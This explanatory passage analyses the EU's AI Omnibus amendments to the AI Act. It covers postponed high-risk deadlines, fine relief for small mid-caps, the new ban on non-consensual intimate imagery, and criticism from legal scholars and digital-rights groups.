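The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The text adopted by the European Union made these changes, among others:

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the AI Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed high-risk uses | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
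| AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| Simplified technical documents | Small and medium-sized firms | Also small mid-caps, roughly firms with 250 to 749 employees |
| Simplified quality management | Firms with fewer than 10 employees | Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies |
| Most fines for small mid-caps | Up to a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is higher | Whichever is lower |
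| Staff knowledge of AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support it |
| Intimate images made without consent | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Mid-caps used to face the higher of the two and now face the lower, so a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now risks €3 million instead of €15 million. The lower limit doesn't apply to banned practices.

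The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. This lets companies plan ahead, but they will have to comply without the standards if those are late again.

Of the four complaints, the Omnibus does most to address those about overlap and small firms. It moves machinery to its own sectoral law and lets the Commission limit duplicate duties for other products. Testing bodies already approved for medical devices may also check the AI in those devices if they apply for approval under the AI Act within 18 months. This should help companies such as Tiplu, which wanted its existing testing body to add the AI requirements to its checklist. The Omnibus clarifies what counts as a safety component, but "appropriate" accuracy is as vague as before.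 Most providers of listed systems still certify themselves.

### The ban on non-consensual intimate images

The AI Omnibus adds a new ban, although it was otherwise meant to reduce duties. The ban covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

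A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban by selling a system without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material with it without significant technical changes. A company that sells a general image generator therefore needs safeguards such as filters and a process for handling reports of misuse, but it doesn't have to make misuse impossible. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would probably fall under criminal law instead.

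This is one of the few places where lawmakers clearly borrowed from the GDPR. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, which is the GDPR's standard for sensitive data. Consent works here because the harm falls on an identifiable person who can refuse. The rest of the ban follows product law, which covers intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The ban also adds more of the wording companies complained about, since providers must judge which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate".

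### Too little or too much

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the Omnibus left them largely intact. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Mazzini, who drafted the Commission's original proposal, also wants deeper changes.

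Raposo is right about most high-risk systems. The maker of the tutoring program will have to meet the same requirements, 16 months later. But "cosmetic" is too strong for machinery makers. Extra time is also useful when the main problem is that standards are late, though it will be wasted if the standards are still missing in December 2027.

Digital-rights groups opposed loosening the rules. In November 2025, shortly before the Commission published its plans for the AI Act and the GDPR, 127 civil society groups and trade unions condemned the plans as the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Lawmakers later removed some of the changes such groups opposed. For example, the Commission had wanted companies to no longer have to register systems they had exempted from the high-risk rules, but the final law keeps the requirement and only shortens the form.

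The delay stayed, although civil society groups had argued against postponement even before the Commission proposed it. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that postponement would ease the pressure and lead to the same discussion a year later. He expected authorities to be lenient at first anyway. Lenient authorities can still act against deliberate and serious violations, but they cannot enforce rules that have been formally postponed. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital-rights group, suggested two years of lenient enforcement for small and medium-sized firms only. This would have helped the firms with the best case for relief without giving large companies such as Microsoft more time.

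Some effects of the delay could outlast it. The high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. The Omnibus clarifies that one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same model. A company that first sells its hiring filter in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting the new requirements. Most software changes too often for the exemption to last long, but it gives the company a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the filter fairer.
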